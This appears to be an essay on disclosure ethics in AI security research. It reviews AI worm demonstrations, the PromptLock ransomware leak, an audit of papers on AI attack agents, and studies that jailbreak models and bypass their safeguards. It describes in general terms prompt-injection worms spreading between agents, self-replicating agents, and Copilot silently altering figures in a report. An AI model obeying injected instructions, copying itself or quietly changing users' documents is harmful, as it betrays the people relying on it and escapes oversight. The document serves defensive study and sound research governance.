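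After Khan's article, Cline tried to cancel the stolen credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February the attacker, or someone else with the same credential, released an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. It stayed available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter proving a point, but a criminal could have installed something much worse.

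The case for full disclosure is that 39 days of private messages got no result, while one article led to a fix in half an hour. The case against it is that a working demonstration gave an attacker the method, though the attacker did not need the article. Khan's mistake was leaving his tests in public view while he waited for an answer, and a team that plans to publish nothing could do the same.

### Have the worm demonstrations led to better defences?

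The clearest improvements came from private reports rather than publication. Microsoft changed Copilot for Word at least twice in response to Måløy's reports before he published anything. The changes were incomplete, but they show that a demonstration on a real product can get an engineer's attention. The added effect of the later publicity is harder to judge.

Morris II prompted less visible change. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* reports that OpenAI told Wired the researchers had apparently found a way to exploit input that an application had not checked or filtered, and that Google did not comment. There is no public sign that a major email provider adopted the team's detector.

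The Toronto paper's effect is also unclear. On the day the paper came out, Anthropic announced that it would give 150 more organisations access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws, according to a New York Times article that also ran in The Star as *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026). The timing was probably a coincidence, since a company can hardly arrange access for 150 organisations in a day. Companies may have patched their systems faster after reading about the worm, but they rarely announce such changes or explain their reasons.

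So far, the predicted harm and the predicted benefit are both hard to find, but six months is a short time for either to appear. A criminal group that started work in June might not have finished, and a detection product could take just as long.

### Can a laboratory result help defenders?

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security testing company Dvuln, questioned how far the Toronto experiment's results apply to real companies. He pointed out in Sharon Goldman's Fortune article *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) that the worm had spread among deliberately vulnerable machines, while companies have monitoring, authentication and other obstacles that could greatly change the outcome. He considered the research an important warning sign but not a surprise.

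Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, told The New York Times that there is usually a meaningful gap between what people can do in a laboratory and the damage they can do in the world. Lahav called AI systems "unpredictable and clumsy" and thought their odd behaviour could set off a company's defences. The Toronto team ran no detection software, so it can't tell from its existing data whether defences would detect the worm. A further experiment could test this by releasing the same worm into the same network with ordinary commercial defences switched on.

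Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result was bigger than Mythos because it showed that even an ordinary downloadable model could keep looking for flaws until it found a way in. He advised companies to spend more on fixing their software. David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper but did not work on the worm, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. He thought it gave researchers a reason to develop countermeasures sooner, and noted that defenders can use AI to find and fix the same flaws.

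McGraw and Lie's views are largely compatible with O'Reilly and Lahav's. The doubters asked how far the worm would get in a real company, while the supporters said companies should act before anyone finds out. O'Reilly and Lahav both expect AI attacks to improve, and Lahav also urged companies to patch as much as they can.

They disagree about how useful it is to alarm people. Ari Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire and now head of the security company RunSybil, told Goldman that most organisations already know of more flaws than they can fix, and struggle to work out which matter. A frightening result may persuade a board to pay for more staff, but it doesn't help those staff decide what to repair first. A paper that showed which defences slowed the worm most would be more useful to them.

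The Toronto work did produce some practical information. O'Reilly noted that such a worm has to move large model files around a network, which creates unusual traffic that defenders can look for. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) that the worm's success rate was high enough to be worrying but low enough to make the experiment a good test for future open-weight models. If a new model did much better with the same tools, defenders would know that the danger had grown, but only people with access to those tools could run the test.

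Publicity can also make a result sound stronger than it is. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Papernot said that defending against the worm would take "a perfectly secure system". But according to his team's Q&A, even basic barriers between parts of a network would substantially limit the spread. An administrator who read only the newspaper might conclude that trying to defend a network against the worm was pointless.

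Anthropic faced sharper criticism for its October study. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne dismissed it as "nifty stunt hacking" in a news report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?*. Michael Bailey, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to arrive but told Engadget that the break-in Anthropic tested was trivial (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*).

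Even Jonas Guan, one of the Toronto worm's creators, agreed in the Formosa Deportiva report that AI worms should not be at the top of anyone's list of AI fears. Exaggerating the threat also makes publication seem more justified than it is. If the threat is remote, warning people about it is less useful, and a team has less reason to risk helping an attacker.

Papernot gives a good reason for academics to build AI worms. He told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), that AI developers decide how much to reveal about security incidents. When they withhold details, academics have to reproduce a threat before they can study defences against it. He wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory. Researchers could then learn more from real attacks and would need to build fewer of their own.

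### The H5N1 papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people, and the two teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily.

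In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Qualified scientists and health officials would get the full papers privately. The Toronto team chose essentially the same policy 15 years later.

The compromise collapsed because no organisation had a system for deciding who should see the details or for stopping them from leaking. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted the details so that they could look for the dangerous mutations in local birds. In February 2012 a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its position, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to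 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The revisions had made clear, among other things, that ferrets did not die after catching Fouchier's virus through the air. Both papers were out in full by the end of June.

The Toronto team ran into the same problem. When it published, it was still working with the university on a way to vet researchers who asked for the code. Until such a process exists, a team that withholds details from attackers also withholds them from defenders.

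The comparison is misleading in other respects. Flu viruses mutate on their own, so a list of dangerous mutations can help health officials even without a terrorist threat. AI-driven worms don't evolve in the wild, so a warning about them is useful only if someone builds one. However, software is much easier to defend. A vendor can send out a patch in days, while a new flu vaccine takes months to make and longer to give to everyone.

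Code is also easier to misuse than a scientific paper about a virus. Recreating the flu strain would take a laboratory, materials and years of training, even with the full method, whereas anyone with a worm's source code already has the worm. The decision to publish the H5N1 methods is therefore a reasonable precedent for publishing a description of how an AI worm works, but a poor one for releasing its source code.

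Two journals controlled when the biologists' papers would appear, which gave a national board time to review them twice. Worm research has no such built-in delay, because a computer scientist can post a preprint the afternoon it is finished without asking anyone.

The debate in biology eventually moved from whether to publish the experiments to whether to do them. Flu researchers paused this kind of work for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and in December 2017 it began allowing them again after case-by-case review. By the time the board first saw the H5N1 papers, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his at a conference. A team planning a worm can avoid this situation by deciding what it would be willing to publish before it builds anything, when it can still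 choose a safer experiment.

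## Deciding which details and code to withhold

Redaction means leaving details out of a publication because they would help an attacker. Many of the same details help honest readers check the result, so a team has to weigh the two uses for each detail. Success counts are easy to decide on and should be published, since readers need them to judge the claim and attackers can do little with them. It is also easy to decide to withhold the exact wording of a prompt that still works, because most readers can follow the argument without it. Source code is a harder decision because it is useful to both attackers and honest readers.

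### Options between full release and silence

Teams often combine several kinds of withholding. Researchers have hardly measured how much each one slows an attacker, so the estimates below are judgements.

| What the team does | Cost to a reader who wants to check the result | How much it probably slows an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes only aggregate results | High: the reader can't look for errors or a badly chosen measure | Little, since detailed results rarely explain how to carry out an attack |
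| Hides the products' names | Fairly high: nobody can repeat the test on the same product, and its users get no warning | Somewhat, until someone guesses the names |
| Omits parts of the method | High: the reader can't tell which part produced the result | A lot for difficult engineering, very little for a simple trick |
| Delays the details | Temporary, if the team keeps its promise | A lot while a fix is on the way, but not afterwards |
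| Releases the defence or test environment without the attack | Moderate: the reader can check the defence for false alarms, but not the attack's success rate | As much as withholding the attack entirely, though attackers can practise against the defence |
| Gives the material only to vetted researchers | Low for those admitted, high for everyone else | A lot, unless a copy leaks |

Publishing only aggregates can keep readers from spotting problems in the results. Readers could spot the problem with the Toronto team's 73.8% figure only because the team also published the underlying counts, which would not help anyone build a worm.

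### What four teams released

Cohen and colleagues linked to the Morris II code on their project's website, which let anyone rerun the tests with other models or larger mailboxes. The code attacked the team's own test assistant, so a criminal would have had to adapt it to attack a commercial product.

Zha and Wang were much more cautious with their cross-platform worm. They notified the maintainers of all three programs before posting the paper. They planned to withhold the programs' names and versions, the locations of the vulnerable files, the worm's wording and their scripts until fixes were available or an agreed date arrived. Readers can still check the proof behind the proposed defence because it does not depend on the withheld details.

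Hiding the names probably gave limited protection. The programs are open source, and the paper mentions well-known programs of the same type and describes the scheduling feature the worm used, so an informed reader could draw up a short list of candidates. Zha and Wang also left out some harmless information. They said the rate at which agents obeyed the worm was "high" for one kind of file and "lower" for another, but gave no percentages. They postponed their measurements of how much the defence slows an agent down, which would mainly have helped people decide whether to use the defence.

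Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied injected instructions that take effect only after a later event, such as the end of a conversation. They named the nine commercial agents they had tested, including OpenAI's Codex and Google Assistant, and reported that the attack succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product. They had not finished notifying the companies, so they withheld the dataset and product-specific details until every company had received a report and had a standard period to respond.

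Zha and Wang did nearly the opposite, and their choice was weaker. The attack relies on a change of phrasing that the paper explains in general terms, so an attacker could try it on the named products without the dataset. Zha and Wang could have finished notifying the companies first, or left the names out until they had.

The researchers offered their detector, DeFuse, and the program that generates their test attacks to vetted researchers on request. The generator is valuable to defenders because retraining existing detectors on its output cut the attack's success rate from 34.3% with no defence to about 8%. DeFuse cut it to 3%. Companies that make other detectors now have to ask for the generator or write their own from the description.

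Guan and colleagues withheld the Toronto worm's code, the design of the agent's reasoning, most of its tools and the name of its language model. They did publish signs of infection that security staff can look for, though a different worm might not leave them. These signs include new login keys that appear automatically and the same stolen passwords turning up on many machines.

Withholding the tools was a better decision than withholding the model's name. The team disclosed that the model came out in 2025 and fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker could try the likely candidates or use a newer model. Withholding the name hinders honest readers more than attackers, because honest readers can't repeat the experiment with the same model.

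### Vetted access

Vetted access means giving withheld code or data only to researchers who pass a check and accept conditions. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues said they were working with the University of Toronto on a process for researchers who wanted the worm's code for defensive work. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that the university had already set one up, but the team's own account is better evidence.

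By early December, neither the team nor the university appeared to have announced that the process was open. The team also appeared not to have released the simulated company network it had promised. The delay over the code is understandable, since a mistake could give a working worm to someone who would misuse it. The network is less dangerous because it contains no worm. Licensing may be one obstacle to releasing it, as some of its machines run Windows.

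Vetting requires rules on who qualifies, who decides and what recipients must do to keep the code safe. The ethics statement by Szczepaniak and colleagues explains none of these. A university post is a poor test of who qualifies, because many people who build detection software work for companies or for themselves. A better test is whether applicants can provide a specific defensive project and a containment plan. Someone outside the research team should decide, since the team may be reluctant to help a critic or a rival.

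The Toronto team could also help other researchers without giving anyone a copy of the worm. A security company could send its detection software to the laboratory, where the team would run the worm against it and return the records. This would take the team's time, and the company would have to trust the team to run the test fairly. But the worm would stay on equipment the team already knows how to seal off.

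### Open-science rules

Withholding code conflicts with a growing expectation that scientists share it. *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the leading security conferences now have policies on artefacts, the code and data that support a paper. For 2027, IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to share the artefacts of accepted papers openly, while USENIX requires authors to share artefacts or justify withholding them.

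USENIX introduced its open-science policy in 2025, and for 2026 it asked authors to submit their artefacts with their papers. One reason it accepted for withholding them was "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". Its 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons for not making artefacts public.

The new wording suits AI-driven worms better. The old exception seemed to expire once defences were in place, and nobody can say when that will happen for a worm that no single fix can stop. But the new wording also makes it easier to withhold code forever. A team could reduce this problem by giving a date when it will reconsider.

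Authors can't withhold everything just because one file is dangerous. Under its 2026 artefact rules, USENIX expected authors to publish the harmless parts and convince reviewers that the rest should be withheld. If the reviewers disagreed, the authors had to share the artefacts or the paper would not be published.

#### How reviewers can check a withheld artefact

Reviewers can examine an artefact that is withheld from the public. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to submit even sensitive artefacts if at all possible and to mark the ones that will not become public. Only the reviewers assigned to the paper may see those.

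A separate committee can then test whether the code works and reproduces the paper's results. In 2026, USENIX assigned at least two members to each artefact, told them to keep it confidential and did not let them retain any part of it. The committee could examine exploits under embargo, and could certify results even if the authors never released the files. USENIX also recommended storing sensitive files in an archive such as Zenodo, which keeps a permanent copy but lets the authors decide who can open it.

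These rules work well for an exploit that a reviewer can run safely on a spare computer. They are riskier for a worm, because each reviewer who downloads it needs a sealed network and creates another copy that someone could steal. The authors could instead give reviewers remote access to the original test network. To make faking the demonstration harder, a reviewer could choose the first infected machine or ask for a flaw the authors had not prepared for. The authors would need the conference's help to do this without revealing their names, since USENIX reviews papers anonymously.

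A successful check can confirm that the worm did what the authors reported on their network, but other researchers still can't test it on a different one.

### How well redaction works

Redaction now gives weak protection to open-source software with known flaws. *Ulysses* (2026) describes an AI system that builds working attacks on web applications. In tests, it produced attacks for publicly known flaws whose official notices included none. The tests included flaws disclosed after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorized attacks on them. The researchers reported every attack to the software's maintainers.

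This result does not show whether someone could rebuild the Toronto worm. A notice about a software flaw points to one mistake in a program that anyone can inspect, but the Toronto paper describes a large system, and a reader would have to design the missing parts and make them work together.

The Toronto team's worm could not reliably copy itself until the researchers wrote special tools. The team concluded that the software around a model limits such an agent more than the model does. If that is right, the software the team withheld was the hardest part to reproduce.

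The withheld Toronto tools may become easier to replace. Open-source toolkits for AI-driven security testing already exist, though they are not worms. Gadi Evron, who helped create one, told CSO that new models can do with a prompt what previously took this kind of software. If he is right, withholding the tools offers less protection with each generation of models.

Published code is not always easy to use. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, by Jelena Mirkovic and two colleagues, examined 97 artefacts that independent evaluators had already used to reproduce papers' main results. Even artefacts that had passed this check could be hard for later researchers to reuse, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse*. An unskilled attacker might have the same trouble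 with a published worm, although running a program as it stands is easier than building new research on it.

Nobody appears to have measured how much redacting a paper delays a capable person trying to build a worm from it. Supporters of redaction assume the delay is long enough to stop small criminal groups, while critics who call redaction useless assume it is short. The public record does not settle the question, because a group that rebuilt the worm for criminal use would have no reason to announce it.

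Researchers could test this without creating more worms. They could give one group of engineers a redacted description of a harmless component, such as a tool that installs ordinary software on unfamiliar machines, and another group the full description. If both groups had similar skills and the same AI tools, the difference in their completion times would show how much the redaction had slowed the first group. The researchers would have to repeat the test as models improved.

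### The PromptLock case

A team can lose control of its code even when it plans its redactions carefully. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. ESET named the program PromptLock. It had come across the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files to check whether antivirus products flag them as dangerous.

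PromptLock came from a laboratory at New York University. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes the prototype, which used an open-weight model to write its attack code as it ran. The researchers tested it on simulations of a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The larger of their two models identified 69% of the sensitive files they had planted. The prototype could not spread to other machines and had no advanced way to avoid detection.

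Md Raz, the study's lead author, said the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. iTnews reported in *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* that the team had not clearly marked it as academic work.

iTnews also wrote that ESET had taken the files for working ransomware made by criminals. That overstates the mistake, because ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept in its first announcement. But it did not know who had made the program, and the warning travelled quickly. Thailand's national response team passed it on in ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025) on 28 August.

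Accounts differ on the timing of the correction. ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, but ESET dated its public update 3 September, at least six days after the announcement. By then, OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents and hazards, had correctly described the prototype as research.

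#### What the team had withheld

*Ransomware 3.0* states that the researchers released no usable ransomware samples. The upload is hard to reconcile with that statement, since ESET listed seven PromptLock files for Windows and Linux. The prototype reportedly did not work outside the laboratory, so the files may have been useless for attacks, but they still let outsiders study its design.

The team was also inconsistent in what it withheld. Raz told CyberScoop that the team had withheld scripts, prompts and records of the program's behaviour because attackers might use them, but the paper's appendix includes parts of the prompts and some of the generated attack code. The behaviour records would probably have been more useful to defenders, because they could help them build a detector.

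Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it started a public discussion of defences. It also forced the team to announce its work earlier than planned. If a less careful company had found the files, it might have blamed a criminal group or a foreign government.

#### Labelling and handling research code

A team that uploads attack code to a shared scanning service is in effect publishing it, because the team can't control who finds it there. To test whether antivirus products detect the code, the team can install those products on isolated machines instead.

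Each file should contain a plain label with the institution, the project and a contact address. Because a criminal could put a false label on real malware, the university's security office should also keep a list of the files' digital fingerprints (short codes calculated from their contents). A company that finds a suspicious file can then ask whether it is on the list. If a label would interfere with an experiment, the team can record the fingerprint of an unlabelled version and keep that version inside the laboratory.

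The program should also include a check that stops it from running anywhere else, as the Toronto worm did. An expert might remove the check, but it would keep someone from launching the program by accident.

One person should approve every transfer of the code out of the laboratory, including those that may not feel like publication, such as backing it up online or pasting it into a commercial AI assistant. The attack on Cline probably leaked in a similar way, through Adnan Khan's public tests.

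## Judging whether a paper met the norms

Reviewers and journalists usually have to judge a team's conduct from its paper. Happe and Cito found that ethics review did not apply to most work on AI attack agents. They also measured what the same papers reported about misuse, disclosure and the release of code. More than half of the papers acknowledged that someone could misuse the work, but few reported doing anything specific about it.

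### How the audit worked

Happe and Cito looked for papers whose main contribution was an autonomous attack agent, meaning a system in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a break-in. To qualify, a paper's authors also had to have tested the agent. In June 2026 Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Much of this research appears only as preprints, so they also checked 186 papers that cited either of two early, influential ones. That added 19 papers, for a total of 54 from 2023 to 2026.

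Happe and Cito drew ten of their eleven questions from the Menlo Report and the 2026 conference rules, and added the eleventh, about future models. Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers separately, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| Question | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Does the paper discuss ethics? | 37% in a separate section, 31% elsewhere in the text, 31% not at all |
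| Whom does the work affect, and who benefits? | 56% named two or more groups, the rest only one |
| Do the authors weigh benefits against harms? | 44% mentioned both, but only 7% weighed them and explained their decision |
| Do they recognise possible misuse? | 57% did |
| Do they consider future models? | 17% did, but only 4% mentioned that better models could increase the harm |
| How did they protect the experiment? | 91% described at least one measure, 33% more than one |
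| Did an ethics board review work that may have needed it? | Nine papers did not mention a review; one mentioned an ethics screening |
| Did they report new flaws to vendors? | The only paper that found any did |
| Did they report bypassed model safeguards to the developer? | 17% bypassed safeguards, and none mentioned reporting it |
| What did they release? | 39% released code and 11% only attack prompts; 7% withheld code or restricted access for safety; 43% did not discuss it |
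| What do they advise defenders to do? | 31% gave some advice, but only 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers |

### What the results mean

In the best-known result, 57% of papers recognised misuse and 15% (eight papers) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted four things as concrete: reporting a new flaw, reporting a bypassed safeguard, restricting access to the code for safety, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Four of the eight papers restricted access, and the other four gave specific advice, such as setting traps that waste a language model's time.

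The size of the gap depends on this definition. If general advice such as installing patches also counts, the share of papers with a countermeasure rises to a third. But even among the 31 papers that recognised misuse, 24 reported no concrete countermeasure.

Happe and Cito counted 91% of papers as having protected the experiment, but they accepted fairly weak measures, such as a line in the agent's prompt listing permitted targets. Such an instruction would be a poor barrier for an agent like the Toronto worm, which got around security controls.

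Researchers bypassed a model's safeguards in nine papers and chose models with weaker safeguards in three more. The practice goes back to the two early papers that Happe and Cito used for their citation search, one of which they wrote. They think researchers now see a bypass as a normal step in getting an agent to work rather than a finding to report. Three teams did warn model developers about dangerous abilities they had observed.

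### Limits of the audit

Happe and Cito measured what papers report, which may differ from what the researchers did. A team may have warned a vendor but left this out of its paper to save space. Some of the teams behind the 43% of papers that did not discuss releasing code may have put theirs online anyway. A reassuring statement can also be misleading, like the PromptLock team's statement that it had released no usable samples.

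Most of the papers also predate the 2026 conference rules, so it would be unfair to say their authors broke them. The results are more useful as a baseline for a later audit. Happe and Cito suspect the rules will lead authors to write more about possible harm without doing more to prevent it.

Happe and Cito's audit excluded benchmarks, evaluations of what models can do, and programs that only generate exploits. Jailbreak studies were also outside its scope, because a jailbreak does not break into a computer. None of the worm demonstrations is among the 54 papers. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how well researchers disclose prompt injections and jailbreaks, which usually have a vendor who could act on a report.

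The numbers are also small. Only four papers withheld code or restricted access, so one more would have raised the share from 7% to 9%. Happe and Cito co-wrote five of the 54 papers, so they scored some of their own work. They published their scoring rules and the score for every paper, so others can check the results.

### Questions to ask about a paper

Happe and Cito end their paper with a checklist for authors. A reviewer or journalist can use a shorter version that focuses on what the research team did.

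| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed, and why did the team go ahead? | Lists only people who benefit | Identifies likely attackers and victims, and justifies the experiment and its publication separately |
| What kept the attack away from outsiders? | "A controlled environment", or instructions the agent could ignore | Barriers the attack could not change, and an account of how the team tested them |
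| Who outside the team checked the plan? | An exemption from the ethics board | Named reviewers who saw the plan before the experiment and could refuse it |
| Whom did the team tell, when, and what was the reply? | "We followed responsible disclosure" | Names, dates and replies, including reports of any bypassed model safeguards |
| What did the team withhold? | Missing code with no explanation | A reason for each omission, a way for defenders to get access, and a date for reconsidering |
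| What can defenders do now? | "Keep systems up to date" | A tested defence or specific signs of attack, with their known weaknesses |
| What would change with a better model? | The tool would work better | How the danger would grow, and which precautions would no longer be enough |

Many of the audited papers would do poorly on the first question. Thirty-nine (72%) justified the work by citing the shortage of security testers or the value of making testing more widely available. Only 17 listed attackers among the people the work might affect.

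A missing answer doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it is a reason to ask the authors. A journalist can also ask the vendor when it received the report, and can search public code sites for files the team supposedly withheld.

### Weak and strong disclosure statements

The first version of the Morris II paper has a good disclosure statement because readers can check it with Google and it includes a reply unfavourable to the researchers. Cohen and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the work and sent them the paper before publishing in March 2024. Google replied on 30 January that the behaviour was intended. After further emails, its AI red team, which attacks Google's own systems to find weaknesses, asked to meet the researchers to discuss the impact on Gemini and possible mitigations.

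The statement in a later version is weaker, even though Cohen and colleagues had by then also notified LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building AI applications. They gave no dates, left out Google's earlier reply, and promised details once the companies responded.

Zha and Wang wrote that they had notified the maintainers of all three agent programs "prior to public release" of their cross-platform worm paper. They gave no date, so readers can't tell whether the maintainers had time for a fix before publication. The missing date matters less because Zha and Wang withheld the programs' names and the worm's text. They did not mention telling OpenAI or Google, whose models complied with the worm in every test.

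#### Is "already known" a good reason not to report?

*ADVERSA* is a useful test of this reason, because its author warned no company on the grounds that the techniques were already well known. An AI attacker made five harmful requests to each of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with up to ten attempts per request. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first attempt. One request worked immediately on both Claude and Gemini.

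The companies knew about jailbreaks, but they may not have known how quickly these particular models could be jailbroken. They would have learned this from a short email with the transcripts.

There are reasonable excuses for not reporting jailbreaks. Companies often exclude them from their bounties or don't reply to reports, and an independent researcher has limited time. The successful requests, which included a phishing email and a program for flooding a server with traffic, were also much less dangerous than instructions for a weapon. But Google's response to Morris II shows that a company may want to discuss a finding even after first deciding that nothing is broken.

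Researchers have a good reason not to report a known flaw if the vendor has already fixed it. The Toronto team would have achieved little by telling Microsoft about old Windows flaws that had patches. If an attack still works, the fact that it is already known can justify publishing without a long delay, since secrecy would protect few people, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from the company that could use it.

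### Four worm demonstrations compared

The answers below come mainly from the teams' own ethics and disclosure statements. Håkon Måløy's work on Copilot for Word was not an academic paper, so that column also draws on press accounts, and "not reported" there means those accounts do not mention the point.

| Question | Morris II | Cross-platform worm | Toronto worm | Copilot for Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
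| Who could be harmed, and why go ahead? | Users of AI assistants; to warn designers before real worms appear; harm from publishing not reported | Users of the affected programs; reasons for going ahead not reported | The public, through new malware; the team judged that the benefits outweighed the risks | Microsoft's customers; a warning would let them take precautions |
| What kept it away from outsiders? | A purpose-built assistant in a laboratory | Isolated tests with the researchers' own accounts; specific barriers not reported | Several barriers outside the infected machines | Not reported |
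| Who outside the team checked the plan? | Not reported | Not reported | University offices advised; independent approval not reported | Not reported |
| Whom did they tell, when, and what was the reply? | OpenAI and Google before publication, with Google's reply dated; later LangChain | All three maintainers before publication; dates and replies not reported | Canadian government bodies before publication; names, dates and replies not reported | Microsoft on 6 March 2026; it confirmed the attack on 31 March |
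| What did they withhold? | Very little; they released code and data and printed an example of the worm | Product names, file locations, the worm's text and scripts, until fixes or an agreed date | Code, most tools and the model's name; vetted access planned | The exact wording |
| What can defenders do now? | Use the team's detector | Adopt the proposed defence; patches for specific programs to follow | Look for signs of infection, patch, and divide networks | Check outside documents and review what Copilot writes |
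| What would change with a better model? | Not reported, though the team expected real worms within a few years | Not reported | Fewer failed attacks and faster spread; experiments would need more containment | Not reported |

All four would pass Happe and Cito's test for a concrete countermeasure, compared with 15% of the papers in the audit. But they are prominent cases, and three are from 2026, so they do not show that the field as a whole has improved.

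Måløy gave the clearest account of disclosure, including dates that iTnews could report. Måløy said nothing about containment, but this omission is probably less serious than it would be for the Toronto worm, because the Copilot attack spreads only when someone uses an infected document. A reviewer should still ask where the test documents went and who could open them.

The same question is more pressing for the cross-platform worm. Zha and Wang connected their agents to messaging services such as Slack and Telegram, and the worm spread without human help once it started. They used only accounts they controlled, but did not explain what would have stopped a message from reaching someone else's agent.

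Guan and colleagues wrote the fullest ethics statement, but it is uneven. They described the benefits of the Toronto research at length but gave the possible harm one sentence, which mentions operational and financial damage to society. They could have identified the people most at risk, such as patients at a hospital with old computers. Their account of containment is much stronger, because a reader can see which barriers the worm would have had to defeat.

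The gaps in the Morris II paper are easier to excuse because it came out two years before the 2026 rules. Cohen and colleagues explained that they tested only their own assistant to avoid releasing a worm into the wild. For the first version they used their own emails, so they had consent from one side of each conversation, but they did not mention asking their correspondents.

### When a good score still leaves risk

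A careful ethics statement can accompany a dangerous release. Happe and Cito found that 70% of the papers that released code or attack prompts recognised misuse and 41% offered a countermeasure, compared with 44% and 26% of the other papers. Authors who publish an attack tool may feel more need to justify it. Adding up the answers to the seven questions would therefore be a mistake, because a good discussion of harm does not make a tool that anyone can download less dangerous.

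Withholding one item may also achieve little if the team releases another that can replace it. *ADVERSA* withheld its attack prompts but announced the release of the AI attacker that writes them. Ordinary models often refuse to write attacks, and GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests in early trials, so the author trained a model that would cooperate. Someone with enough computing power could use the released attacker to produce new prompts.

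Even a team that withholds the right things can't control what others publish. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) described an agent that breaks into a computer through a flawed web application, then installs a language model and a copy of itself there. The new copy can then attack another computer. Palisade Research put the agent's full code online in May.

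The Palisade agent is not a full substitute for the Toronto worm. Air and colleagues tested it on four types of web flaw, while the Toronto worm dealt with a much more varied network. Withholding the Toronto code probably still makes an attacker's work harder, but less so than if nobody had published anything similar.

Good disclosure does not guarantee a fix, as Måløy found with Copilot for Word, and the remaining risk was serious. In his demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report without telling the user, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

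Published attack tools can also become more dangerous as models improve, but only two of the 54 audited papers acknowledged this. In tests by Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 4 completed the break-in and copying in 6% of attempts, while the newer Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Before approving the release of an attack agent because it usually fails, a reviewer should check how it performs with the newest model and expect the next one to do better.
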